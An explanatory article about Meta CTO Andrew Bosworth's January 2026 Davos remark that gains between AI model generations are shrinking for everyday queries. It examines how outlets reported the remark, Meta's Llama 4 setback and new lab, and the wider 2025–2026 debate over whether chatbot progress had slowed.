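# Andrew Bosworth's January 2026 Davos remark that everyday users may see smaller AI improvements

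## Who is Andrew Bosworth, and where did Meta stand in AI in January 2026?

Andrew Bosworth is the chief technology officer of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In January 2026, in Davos, Switzerland, he said that each new generation of AI models improves less on everyday queries, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, a fact or a short piece of writing. He thought models were still improving a lot at specialised tasks, which need expert knowledge or many steps, and gave law and health as examples. He illustrated the point by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, two models from Meta's rival OpenAI.

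If Bosworth is right, a company that serves the general public gains less from a better model than from better products built around existing models. That conclusion suited Meta, which then had billions of users but no leading model.

### Bosworth's two jobs

Bosworth, whom most people call Boz, joined Facebook in 2006 as roughly its tenth engineer. According to Meta's *Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth*, the company's biography of him, he built the original News Feed, Messenger and Groups, and later ran the advertising business while its yearly revenue went from $4 billion to $40 billion. In 2017 he set up Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, and he has headed it ever since. He became chief technology officer as well in 2022, as Ball notes in *Interviewing Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth on the Metaverse*. (Meta has since given him a third job, running a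 group that brings AI agents into the company's own work.)

Reality Labs sells devices to consumers, and by the end of 2025 Bosworth was betting above all on glasses with a built-in AI assistant. *Charting the Next Frontier With AI*, his look back at that year, called them "the defining new hardware category of the AI era" and reported sales in the millions. He wrote that they could be smart "in ways that go far beyond answering questions or writing code". He also wrote that "the jumps we make each generation are bigger", but he was describing the search for a successor to phones and laptops, not chatbots, so the line does not contradict his Davos remark. It suggests that he expected ordinary people to notice progress in new devices.

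The rest of the company had a similar focus. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* that nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising on its apps, and that better AI mainly helps keep people using them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, had told investors that glasses would be "the main way" for very advanced AI to enter daily life.

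Bosworth did not run the team that builds Meta's language models. He spoke in Davos as an executive whose products depend on them.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

Every chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text after being trained on huge amounts of it. Companies release these models in families, and a model generation is a major numbered release in a family. One example is GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

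As OpenAI explained in *GPT‑4*, the main training run taught the model to predict the next word in a document. The resulting base model was capable but awkward to use, because it might answer a question or might continue the text in a way the user didn't want. Post-training follows the main run and makes a model useful, reliable and safe. OpenAI used human feedback to steer GPT-4 towards better answers, and spent six months on this sort of adjustment. The feedback training did not raise the model's exam scores. But on a test of common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, while the post-trained model did clearly better. So post-training can make a large difference to users even when it doesn't raise exam scores.

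A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. One that OpenAI used for GPT-4 has 14,000 multiple-choice problems in 57 subjects. OpenAI also gave the model exams written for people. In the best-known result, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. But OpenAI acknowledged, nearly three years before Davos, that the difference between the two models "can be subtle" in casual conversation and came out only when a task was complex enough. The gap between easy and hard requests is older than Bosworth's remark, so it doesn't by itself prove that progress for everyday users had recently slowed.

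GPT-4o followed on 13 May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), it only matched GPT-4 Turbo, an improved version of GPT-4, on English text and code. But it was better with images and could respond to speech in about a third of a second on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for the older voice mode with GPT-4. OpenAI also began to offer it for free. ChatGPT subscribers had been using GPT-4 for fourteen months by then, so the release could be a minor update for them but a large jump for free users.

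OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems and the reasoning model solved 83%, OpenAI (2024) reported. In the same announcement, the company warned that GPT-4o would remain more capable for "many common cases" in the near term because o1-preview could not yet browse the web or accept files. This is a clear example of Bosworth's pattern, although the missing features explain part of it.

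GPT-5 combined the two lines on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a quick model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. All users, including free ones, got access with usage limits. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 was better at requests that take several steps and several tools. Handling such requests is the work of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task instead of only replying. For example, a chatbot can list train connections, while an agent could also buy the ticket and add the trip to a calendar.

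In August 2025, GPT-5 took over from GPT-4o and a handful of other models as the default in ChatGPT, so regular users who judged the change that month were comparing it with GPT-4o or a reasoning model rather than the GPT-4 of March 2023. The two models Bosworth named, GPT-4 and GPT-5, came out 29 months apart, and voice, images, free access and reasoning all arrived in between. How large the leap looks depends a lot on which comparison a person makes.

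### Llama 4 and the new lab

Meta's family of models was Llama, which outside developers could download and build on. In January 2025 Zuckerberg said that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Llama 4 came out in April and did not lead. Maverick, the stronger of its two versions, first appeared in second place on LMArena, a website where visitors choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. But Meta had entered a customised version, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports. That version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, and it dropped to fifth place when LMArena corrected for style. The standard Maverick ranked 32nd. LMArena complained that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

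The fall from 2nd to 32nd makes Maverick look worse than it was. The Decoder noted that the differences between models on LMArena were often marginal, and Maverick initially scored 49 points on the firm Artificial Analysis's index of seven tests, one point below GPT-4o. Its weakness was clearer on long texts. In a test of how well models follow long, layered stories, Maverick was 28.1% accurate at 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 90.6% accurate.

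Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on early problems in the services that ran the model, and denied that Meta had trained it on test questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises a Financial Times interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, who said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was well placed to know, but he had fallen out with the new management and, by his own account, had hardly worked on the language models since the first Llama.

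LMArena results are an awkward measure of how well a model handles everyday queries. They come from ordinary people's votes, which can reward presentation as well as substance, so they need more careful interpretation than scores on exams with right answers.

Zuckerberg responded on 30 June 2025 by gathering Meta's AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people in almost every field. In an internal memo, which Goldman (2025) described in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, he held out the prospect of "personal superintelligence for everyone". He chose Alexandr Wang to lead the new organisation. Wang had founded Scale AI, a company that labels data for training models, and he became Meta's first chief AI officer as part of a deal in which, according to *Life After Llama*, Meta paid $14.3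 billion for 49% of Scale. In the memo, Zuckerberg also named 11 researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In August Wang split the organisation into four groups, for research, training, products and infrastructure. In October Meta cut 600 of the organisation's jobs. People familiar with the matter told CNBC that the cuts helped persuade LeCun to leave. CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) gives the fullest account of that autumn.

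By December the press had reported that Meta was developing two models, Mango for images and video and Avocado for text, with programming as a particular strength. According to the Wall Street Journal, Wang had told staff about both in an internal question session. The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026* relayed the planned date, the first half of 2026. CNBC's sources said that many inside Meta had expected Avocado before the end of 2025 and were now talking about the first quarter of 2026. A Meta spokesperson replied that there had been "no meaningful timing changes". Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Avocado was expected in the spring, possibly as a closed model, which customers pay to use and cannot download. Bloomberg's sources also said that Meta was using rivals' open models, including Google's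 Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, to help train Avocado, according to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*.

Much of this came from unnamed insiders, and the dates do not quite agree. Still, Llama 4 was clearly Meta's most recent major model at the start of January 2026, when its competitors included GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. Meta was already building consumer products without waiting for a successor. Vibes, its feed of AI-generated videos, relied on models from outside companies Midjourney and Black Forest Labs. The new lab delivered its first important models internally in January, and Muse Spark, the first to reach the public, came later.

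### Davos week

"Davos" is shorthand for the Annual Meeting of the World Economic Forum. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum Annual Meeting 2026 at Davos* describes the Forum as a Geneva-based non-profit for cooperation between governments and business. The 2026 meeting ran from 19 to 23 January. It drew nearly 3,000 people from 130 countries, including close to 830 chief executives and chairs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting 2026* (2026).

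The World Economic Forum sets the official programme and streams some of its sessions. Companies and news organisations also hold their own events in the town. The Forum's *Guidelines for Sustainable Side Events* advises "other organizations" that host private and accredited events during the week. Semafor, the news company behind *Live from the Promenade*, interviewed executives in a hotel, and a hotel badge was enough to get in. An executive who speaks at a side event during the meeting need not be on the Forum's programme.

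Bosworth briefed reporters in this second setting on 21 January, "on the sidelines" of the meeting, according to the Reuters report *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month* (Dastin, 2026). Most people learn what a speaker says at such a briefing from the reporters there, who choose which sentences to quote.

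## What did Bosworth say in Davos, and how was it reported?

Bosworth compared GPT-4 with GPT-5 on stage with the American news company Axios, a day before the Reuters briefing. The comparison became known through a paraphrase in The Decoder, a technology news site. He spoke about AI at three events in Davos on 20 and 21 January, and most of the coverage of all three was about something else.

### Tuesday at Axios House

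The journalist Ina Fried interviewed Bosworth on Tuesday 20 January at Axios House, where Axios held its Davos interviews. The chief executives of the drug company Takeda and the New York Times Company were on the same programme.

The Decoder reported the remark in *Meta's AI lab ships first models internally after six months*. According to the article, Bosworth noted that improvements for everyday queries are shrinking from one model generation to the next, with GPT-4 to GPT-5 as the example. The article adds that he still saw significant gains in legal analysis, health diagnostics and personalisation, and therefore believed the industry's enormous investments in AI would eventually pay off. (Personalisation means using memory, context or personal data to fit answers to one user.)

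Bosworth's remark about everyday queries was a concession in an argument about money. It raises the question of who will pay for better models if they no longer impress people who want a recipe. According to The Decoder, his answer was that the value lies in uses where models are still improving a lot.

The Decoder put none of this in quotation marks. It set the words about GPT-4 and GPT-5 between dashes, and it is unclear whether Bosworth named the two models or the writer added them to explain what a generation is. Axios posted a video of the interview, and Fried pointed her readers to it in her newsletter, Axios' *AI+* (2026). No transcript has turned up, so his exact words on this point remain unchecked.

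Axios' own articles leave the remark out. Axios (2026) reported his comparison of the AI boom to the building of the railways, and his prediction of "winners and losers" among the companies involved. In a write-up of the whole event, Axios reported his view that people buy Meta's smart glasses because they like the AI features, and keep using them because they are also good for taking photos, making calls and listening to music.

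In the same write-up, Bosworth defended training AI on what users type and say. If an AI learns which questions people ask, and in what context, he argued, it may in future be "better at answering those types of questions", and people who forbid such training risk "robbing future consumers of value". He thought consumers would decide for themselves how much data to give up in exchange for a better service. Meta has an obvious interest in that argument, since it wants the data. But the argument holds only if the answers ordinary people get can still improve, and Bosworth made it in the same interview in which he reportedly said that the gains on everyday queries were shrinking.

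### Wednesday's briefing and live interview

At the press briefing the next day, Bosworth said that Meta Superintelligence Labs had delivered its first models inside the company that month. He called them "very good" and said the team was not quite six months into the work. Dastin reported for Reuters that Bosworth did not specify which models he meant. None of the coverage includes a benchmark score or a comparison with a rival to support his opinion of the unreleased models.

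He also told the reporters that recent advances had produced models that could handle the questions "you ask every day with your family, your kids", and that further development could still improve results for more complex queries. He expected consumer AI to take a firmer shape in 2026 and 2027, so he thought those years were important for getting products to market.

Dastin gave only the premise and the conclusion of this argument, but the steps between them are easy to infer. A company that wants to sell an AI product for the home has to wait until models can handle ordinary questions. Its competitors can then build one too, so the companies that move early have the best chance to shape people's habits.

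In the quotation about family and kids, Bosworth told Reuters that models are already good enough for everyday queries. The Decoder's paraphrase makes a different claim, that each generation adds less than the one before. A model could be good enough at recipes and still be getting better at them quickly. The two claims are consistent, since a model that already answers most ordinary questions well has less left to gain, but the quotation doesn't replace the missing transcript.

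Also on Wednesday, Bosworth spoke with Alex Heath, who writes the technology newsletter Sources, before a live audience at another venue in the town. Heath (2026), in *why meta did its big metaverse layoffs*, focused on Reality Labs, which had cut 10% of its staff because headset sales had failed to take off. Bosworth was blunter about AI models than he had been with Reuters. Heath posted the next day that Bosworth had called Llama 4 a "disappointment" that "didn't have a point of view" and "wasn't amazing at anything". Gairola (2026), in *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth Calls Llama 4 A 'Disappointment'*, reported on that post and added that, according to Heath, Meta planned to release the new model in the first half of the year and was still discussing whether and how to make it open.

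The full interview came out the following week. Heath introduced it in *Meta's CTO on VR layoffs, glasses, and the next AI model* with a list of subjects, including Meta's new way of building models and the difficulty of putting advertisements into chatbots. Bosworth told him that the first internal feedback on the new model had been "tremendous". Heath wrote of one model, while Dastin had written of several, and neither could say whether it was Avocado.

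Bosworth's complaint about Llama 4 fits his remark about everyday queries rather well, although Heath's introduction doesn't mention such queries. If every leading model can provide a recipe or a quick fact, people have little reason to switch to one that is adequate at most things and outstanding at none. Bosworth may not have had that connection in mind.

### Which words are his own

The table lists what he said about AI models at the three events, and shows how directly each statement has reached the public.

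| Statement | Occasion | Direct quotation or paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gains between model generations, such as GPT-4 to GPT-5, are shrinking for everyday queries | Axios House, 20 January | Paraphrase by The Decoder |
| Law, health and personalisation still see significant gains | Axios House, 20 January | Paraphrase by The Decoder |
| Training on users' questions can make AI "better at answering those types of questions" | Axios House, 20 January | Direct quotation in Axios |
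| Models can already handle what people "ask every day" | Press briefing, 21 January | Part quotation, part paraphrase by Dastin |
| Answers to more complex queries could still improve | Press briefing, 21 January | Paraphrase by Dastin |
| Meta's first new models are "very good" | Press briefing, 21 January | Direct quotation in Dastin |
| Llama 4 "wasn't amazing at anything" | Sources Live, 21 January | Direct quotation by Heath, repeated by Gairola |
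| Early feedback on the new model was "tremendous" | Sources Live, 21 January | One-word quotation in Heath |

The statement that made news is therefore among the least directly documented. The Decoder probably got the general idea right, since Dastin recorded a similar contrast between ordinary and harder questions when reporting on a different event, but the details are less certain.

One passage in The Decoder's article can be checked against its source, the Reuters report. At the briefing, Bosworth mentioned "a tremendous amount of work to do post-training" before a model is ready for staff and consumers, and Dastin noted that he was speaking generally about how development works. The Decoder omitted that qualification and presented the remark as a comment on Meta's new models. Techzine's *Meta CTO* and eWEEK's *Meta's Superintelligence Labs Hits First Breakthrough AI Models* (2026) similarly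 presented it as a statement about the work still ahead for Meta.

The change does little harm, because Bosworth had also said that the technology was not yet finished, so Meta's models probably did need more work. But a qualification was lost in the paraphrase, and the same could have happened to the remark about GPT-4 and GPT-5. He may have limited that remark to typed questions, or called it his own impression. Without a transcript, the main contrast is more reliable than the exact phrasing.

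### What other outlets led with

Reuters led with the internal models in its headline and first sentence, and put the line about family and kids in the tenth of twelve paragraphs. The Khaleej Times, a Dubai newspaper, reran Dastin's report under the Reuters headline. The Jerusalem Post kept the opening and the quotations, and added a subheading about Meta's "tremendously chaotic year", Bosworth's description of 2025.

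Several technology sites rewrote the story in more excited terms than the original. eWEEK used "breakthrough" in its headline and described a dramatic turnaround after Llama 4, although Bosworth's own phrase was "very good" and nobody outside Meta had tried the models. TechCentral.ie's *Meta unveils first AI models from new Superintelligence Lab* (2026) had a subheading about the first signs of success for a long-term strategy. Techzine also led with the models and did not mention the everyday questions until its last paragraph.

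The meaning of Bosworth's remark about everyday questions changed as other outlets repeated it. In Dastin's report, Bosworth was describing what recent advances in AI had made possible, and he did not suggest that only Meta's models could do it. eWEEK used the same quotation to illustrate Meta's focus on everyday applications, turning a general observation about AI into a selling point for Meta. Cygnus (2026) went further in *Meta's New AI Lab Delivers First Internal Models*, writing in the headline that Meta was sharpening its "consumer AI push".

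Someone who saw only that headline would expect Meta to bring more AI to ordinary people, while someone who saw only The Decoder's would expect ordinary people to get less out of AI. Both headlines are about the same executive in the same week, and he could consistently have meant that new models would impress consumers less and that Meta would therefore put its effort into products built on them.

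Axios, which conducted the interview, led with investment. Fried's Axios story, *In Davos, the AI bubble is always someone else's problem* (2026), was about who would lose money if the boom ended. It quoted Bosworth, who acknowledged that many companies would not survive long enough to profit, alongside executives from Google, Snowflake and several smaller firms. The story also led her newsletter on 22 January. The write-up of the event was about wearables and consumer data. Heath's newsletter led with job cuts, and Gairola led with Llama 4.

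The Decoder appears to have been the only outlet to put the remark about smaller gains in a headline. It was also the only one of these outlets to combine the two events. Its headline joins the news from Wednesday's briefing to the opinion from Tuesday's interview, and the article credits both Reuters and Axios at the end. A reader could easily think that Bosworth presented the new models and played down their importance at the same time. He made the two statements on different days, to different people, and his comment about shrinking gains was apparently about the whole industry.

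The choice of lead is not surprising, since the internal models were new information about a company that investors follow closely. The remark on everyday queries was a general opinion, and Bosworth gave no figures to support it in any of the coverage.

### Are gains shrinking, are they over, or is AI slowing down?

The Decoder's headline ends with "CTO says big leaps for everyday users may be over". This is a stronger claim than the article's statement that improvements on everyday queries "are getting smaller".

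Improvements can get smaller for a long time without stopping. Suppose one model answers 60 out of 100 everyday questions well, the next answers 80, and the one after that answers 90. The gain falls from 20 questions to 10, but each new model halves the number of bad answers, from 40 to 20 and then to 10, so a daily user might well be pleased. Whether the step from 80 to 90 still counts as a big leap depends on what that user cares about.

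The headline also replaces queries with users, but people who make everyday queries have other needs too. Someone who asks for a recipe on Monday may want to understand a rental contract or a blood test on Tuesday, and by Bosworth's account models are still getting much better at such tasks. Personalisation is an even clearer case, because an assistant that remembers a child's nut allergy gives an everyday user a better answer to a plain question about dinner. The Decoder's article lists personalisation among the areas with significant gains, which is a reason to doubt its headline.

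The article attributes only an observation to Bosworth, whereas the site's headline makes a forecast, though it hedges with "may." A reader could take the headline narrowly, to mean that a new model will no longer astonish the general public as GPT-4 did. That is a reasonable guess for anyone who accepts that the gains are shrinking.

His other statements in Davos make it doubtful that he would have accepted the forecast in its broad form. He told Reuters that the next two years would matter for consumer products. According to Axios, he told Fried that "consumers and societies are ultimately the beneficiaries" of the rush to build data centres. He also argued for training on users' questions on the assumption that the answers would get better. These remarks show that he was not telling people to stop expecting large gains, though a technology executive can be expected to say such things,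 and they are not evidence that the gains were on the way. At most, his recorded words support the claim that a new model, taken alone, now improves the answer to an everyday query less than new models used to.

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 can show that one step was small, but showing that the steps are getting smaller requires at least one earlier step, such as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The Decoder mentions no earlier step and no measurement, though Bosworth may have had both in mind. His impression is worth something because a chief technology officer sees more than most people of how the public uses AI, but it also suited his company. The evidence supports the statement that he made this observation, but the observation itself needs testing against data.

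Bosworth did not say in any of the coverage that AI progress was slowing, and his remarks don't imply it. The Decoder paraphrased him as describing shrinking gains on everyday queries and, directly afterwards, significant gains in law, health and personalisation. He also told Reuters that there was room for improvement on complex queries. Smaller gains on everyday queries would mean slower progress overall only if those queries were a fair measure of a model's capability, and his contrast with specialised tasks implies that they are not. His warning that some AI companies would fail doesn't point to a slowdown either, because he compared them to railway companies, many of which went bankrupt while the railways themselves kept growing.

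## Who else said that chatbots had stopped getting visibly better?

In August 2025, five months before Bosworth's remark, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that models would not get much better at chatting. The idea had begun to spread that month because OpenAI's new GPT-5 disappointed many people.

People who said chatbots had stopped getting visibly better meant different things. Some critics suspected that the technology had stalled. In August, Altman thought the chat format was saturated, meaning that models were already about as good at conversation as they would get. By December he was saying instead that consumers want something other than intelligence, such as a chatbot that remembers them. A stalled technology would also hold back lawyers and programmers, while a saturated chat format affects only people who chat.

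### The complaints about GPT-5

Many of the early complaints were about GPT-5's manner. Users found it colder than GPT-4o and compared it to an "overworked secretary", according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025). One Reddit user described losing "my only friend overnight". OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. It brought GPT-4o back within days and made GPT-5 warmer.

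In Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, the technology journalist Casey Newton called this the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. But Newton found GPT-5 clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding, creative writing and other tasks, and often faster. The article discloses that Newton's partner works for Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Altman told Newton and other reporters that revenue from developers, who pay to build OpenAI's models into their own software, had roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch. Developers were evidently trying GPT-5, though some may only have been curious.

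The backlash against GPT-5 is poor evidence that it answered everyday queries no better than GPT-4o. People were angry about losing a familiar product, and a model can become more accurate and less likeable at the same time. The protest was also small relative to ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, with about 4,000 people signing a petition to bring GPT-4o back.

The Information, an American technology publication, reported in July 2026 that growth in ChatGPT's weekly users had slowed after the GPT-5 launch. The service was about to reach one billion weekly users, seven months later than OpenAI had hoped. A Chinese summary of that report, IT之家's *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年* (2026), attributes the slower growth to both users' complaints about GPT-5 and competition from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. If people left for a chatbot they liked better, they could still notice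 differences between chatbots.

### Had the technology stalled?

On the day GPT-5 launched, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote in *GPT-5 hot take* that it showed "good progress on many fronts" but was "still part of the pack, not a giant leap forward". His main evidence was that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored higher on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that OpenAI had left out of its presentation. Marcus had also expected GPT-5 to leave certain problems unsolved, and he said that none of them appeared to be solved.

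Marcus has long argued that companies can't reach human-level AI just by scaling (training bigger models on more data), and he took GPT-5 as support for that view. But a rival's higher score on one test shows only that OpenAI had lost its lead there, not that the field had slowed down. If anything, it suggests that others were catching up fast.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who also writes books about avoiding digital distraction, offered an explanation in a New Yorker essay that August and summarised it on his website. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport wrote that companies had made GPT-3 and GPT-4 so much better mainly by enlarging the model and using more text in its main training run. He said this approach began to bring smaller gains some time after GPT-4, so from about autumn 2024 the companies turned to post-training for particular kinds of task. Newport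 compared the main run to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He thought post-training could produce better products but not the large leaps that technology executives were promising.

Newport's account would explain Bosworth's observation fairly well. A bigger main training run tends to improve a model at everything, including recipes, whereas post-training helps most with the tasks a company chooses to work on. If companies choose programming and mathematics, a person who asks for recipes may notice little improvement.

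The weak point in Newport's argument is his assumption that souping up models yields only modest gains. He knew about the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 but dismissed them as a confusing series with better benchmark scores and no large leaps in practical ability. He relied partly on Marcus, who told him he didn't hear many companies say 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models. Marcus was giving an impression from conversations, and Newport cited no survey or measurement to support it.

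New Scientist and the Financial Times also published articles suggesting a slowdown. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied to all three publications in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, published in Obsolete. He mainly objected that people compared GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 as a leap over much older technology.

Lovely asked the New Scientist reporter, Alex Wilkins, which benchmarks showed a smaller leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Wilkins named two. On a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 added only a few points. On a coding test, the scores were 0%, 67% and 93.4%. But visible gains shrink as a score nears its maximum, which is called a ceiling effect. GPT-4's score left only 33 points to gain on the coding test, so GPT-5 could not have repeated the 67-point jump even with a perfect score.

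Lovely therefore preferred a measure without a maximum. The research organisation METR estimates how long a programming task can take a human before a model fails at it half the time. The estimate was nine seconds for GPT-3, 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. It grew about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Lovely conceded that this might point to a relative slowdown. But GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, while GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3. Task length doubled about every 6.1 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, compared with about every 6.7 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the pace had slightly increased. The leap from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which had amazed the first users of ChatGPT, was also only about eightfold.

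These numbers are strong evidence against a stall, but they come from programming. Lovely wrote in Obsolete that much of the progress was "effectively invisible to non-experts" because it was in technical subjects. Although he rejected the claim that progress had slowed, his view matched much of what Bosworth later said.

Lovely also found that the Financial Times had shortened a quotation from Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Brundage had told the newspaper that it made sense for people to focus more on applications of AI, and added that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper left out the second part and updated its article after he complained.

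Later test results go against the suspicion of a stall. Fast Company Middle East's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived* summarises Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that models had gone from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline on a test of real software problems within a year. The best models had also gained 30 percentage points on a very hard exam.

### Altman's dinner with reporters

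On 14 August 2025, a week after the GPT-5 launch, Altman and two of his executives met ten reporters in a San Francisco restaurant. Newton, one of the ten, described the dinner as damage control. He resorted to handwritten notes because the dinner was so loud that a phone could hardly pick up the conversation.

Sam Altman said that "the models have already saturated the chat use case", according to a CNBC article that survives as Newsio's *Sam Altman on GPT-6* (2025). He added that they were "not going to get much better" and might even get worse. CNBC marked a gap between those last two statements, so he may have given a reason that the published version omits. The article had just mentioned that he relied on ChatGPT for everything from work to parenting questions.

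Journalists understood the remark in different ways:

- TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6* took him to mean that chatbot capability may have plateaued. It put the quotation under a subheading that called the AI industry "saturated".
- For the technology site Futurism, Tangermann, in *After Disastrous GPT-5, Sam Altman Pivots to Hyping Up GPT-6*, connected it to critics' fears of a plateau in AI generally.
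- The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* thought he was probably talking about OpenAI's bet on agents, which need not be better at small talk.

The Decoder's reading best fits Altman's other remarks that evening. Roytburg reported that Altman also said OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. He would hardly have said that if he believed the technology had stalled. The subheading about a saturated industry is mistaken, since Altman was speaking about chat.

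He expected the next improvement for consumers to come from memory. According to CNBC, he said "People want memory" and that they also want features that require OpenAI to understand them. He wanted GPT-6 to adapt to each user's preferences and routines.

The remark went against Altman's interests in one way, because it meant that the core function of ChatGPT, OpenAI's main consumer product, had little room to improve. But it also helped him that week, because it implied that GPT-5's lukewarm reception was due to saturation in chat rather than a failure by OpenAI, and that reporters should look to the next product instead. He gave no measurements in any of these accounts.

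### "Not more IQ"

Altman returned to the subject on 16 December 2025, when Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him at OpenAI's headquarters for the Big Technology Podcast. According to Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, OpenAI had declared a "Code Red" after Google released its impressive Gemini 3 model.

In *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, Altman told Kantrowitz that "the main thing consumers want right now is not more IQ," using IQ to mean a model's raw intelligence. Companies that buy AI for their own work "still do want more IQ," he said, so OpenAI would improve its models in different ways for different uses. He also predicted models with "significant gains" over GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest, within about three months.

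Altman's August claim was about what models can do in a chat, while the December claim was about what people want and could be true even if chatbots could still improve a lot. For example, a user may be happy with a chatbot that gets one fact in twenty wrong because the errors do no harm or the user never notices them. A smarter model would give that user better answers without making the user any happier.

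Altman had commercial reasons to make both claims. If Google had the more impressive model, that would hurt OpenAI less if consumers cared about other things. Memory would also help OpenAI keep its users. Kantrowitz pointed out that people who had entrusted years of decisions to ChatGPT would find it very hard to switch to a competitor. And OpenAI needed enterprises to want more intelligence, because it had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure with a yearly revenue of about $20 billion.

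He had better information than most outsiders, since OpenAI can see how hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. The company's sales also fit what he said, as its business with developers grew faster than ChatGPT in 2025. But sales growth is only indirect evidence of what buyers want, because developers may have bought more because of lower prices or new features.

### From Davos to December 2026

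The debate in 2026 was more about who benefits from better models than about whether models were improving. In January, OpenAI's head of products, Fidji Simo, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that models could already do far more than most people used them for, as The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in February, the analyst Benedict Evans wrote that talk of this gap between ability and use seemed like a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacked "clear product-market fit", that is, a product that a large market really wants.

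Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team and a former head of AI at Tesla, made the remark closest to Bosworth's in a 9 April post on X, which Thread Reader preserves in full. He wrote that models had not made their most noticeable strides in "typical queries around search, writing, advice", even for people who paid $200 a month for the best ones. He called the recent improvements in programming, mathematics and research "nothing short of staggering", and said models could now finish programming work that he would have expected to take days or weeks.

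Karpathy gave two reasons. First, companies improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A computer can score a program by running tests on it, but writing is much harder to score. Second, business customers pay more for technical work, so the companies assign most of their people to it.

This goes further than anything Bosworth or Altman said, because it implies that answers to everyday queries lag partly because of companies' choices. If so, chat may not be saturated, and answers to ordinary questions might improve faster if companies put more effort into them. Karpathy offered observations rather than data, but he knows how companies train models, and he was criticising an industry he used to work in rather than promoting a product. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) used the post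 four days later to explain why enthusiasts and doubters seemed to be talking about different technologies.

In May, the newsletter writer Azeem Azhar told Fast Company that nobody needs "Nobel scientist intelligence to appeal a parking ticket". He compared the best models to an 8K television, which most viewers can barely tell from a 4K set. Max Weinbach, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, disagreed. He said in the same article that a cheap model might need six attempts to produce a right answer, and that almost every user would rather pay $20 a month to get one the first time. He also thought that people come to regret settling for an adequate version of something they use daily.

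Weinbach is right that the argument about good-enough models overlooks reliability. Reliability matters even for simple requests, and users can notice it there. Azhar accepted part of this, since he expected cheap AI to create habits that would eventually make people want the best models.

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, used an example very close to Bosworth's. In *When will language models be good enough?*, published in July, Raffel (2026) asked whether models need to settle open problems in mathematics "when we ask them to give us a taco recipe". He also compared language models to airliners. Many people in the 1960s expected planes to keep getting faster. Engineers knew how to make them faster, but airlines still fly at roughly the speed of the Boeing 747 because supersonic flight costs too much for the time it saves.

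Raffel argued that the same could happen to AI. He cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training leading models grows about fivefold each year, while the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. On those figures, a model that is good enough for recipes soon becomes very cheap, while a better one becomes very expensive. Raffel accepted that models were improving but doubted that most uses justified the price, and he wanted researchers to concentrate on shrinking good models instead.

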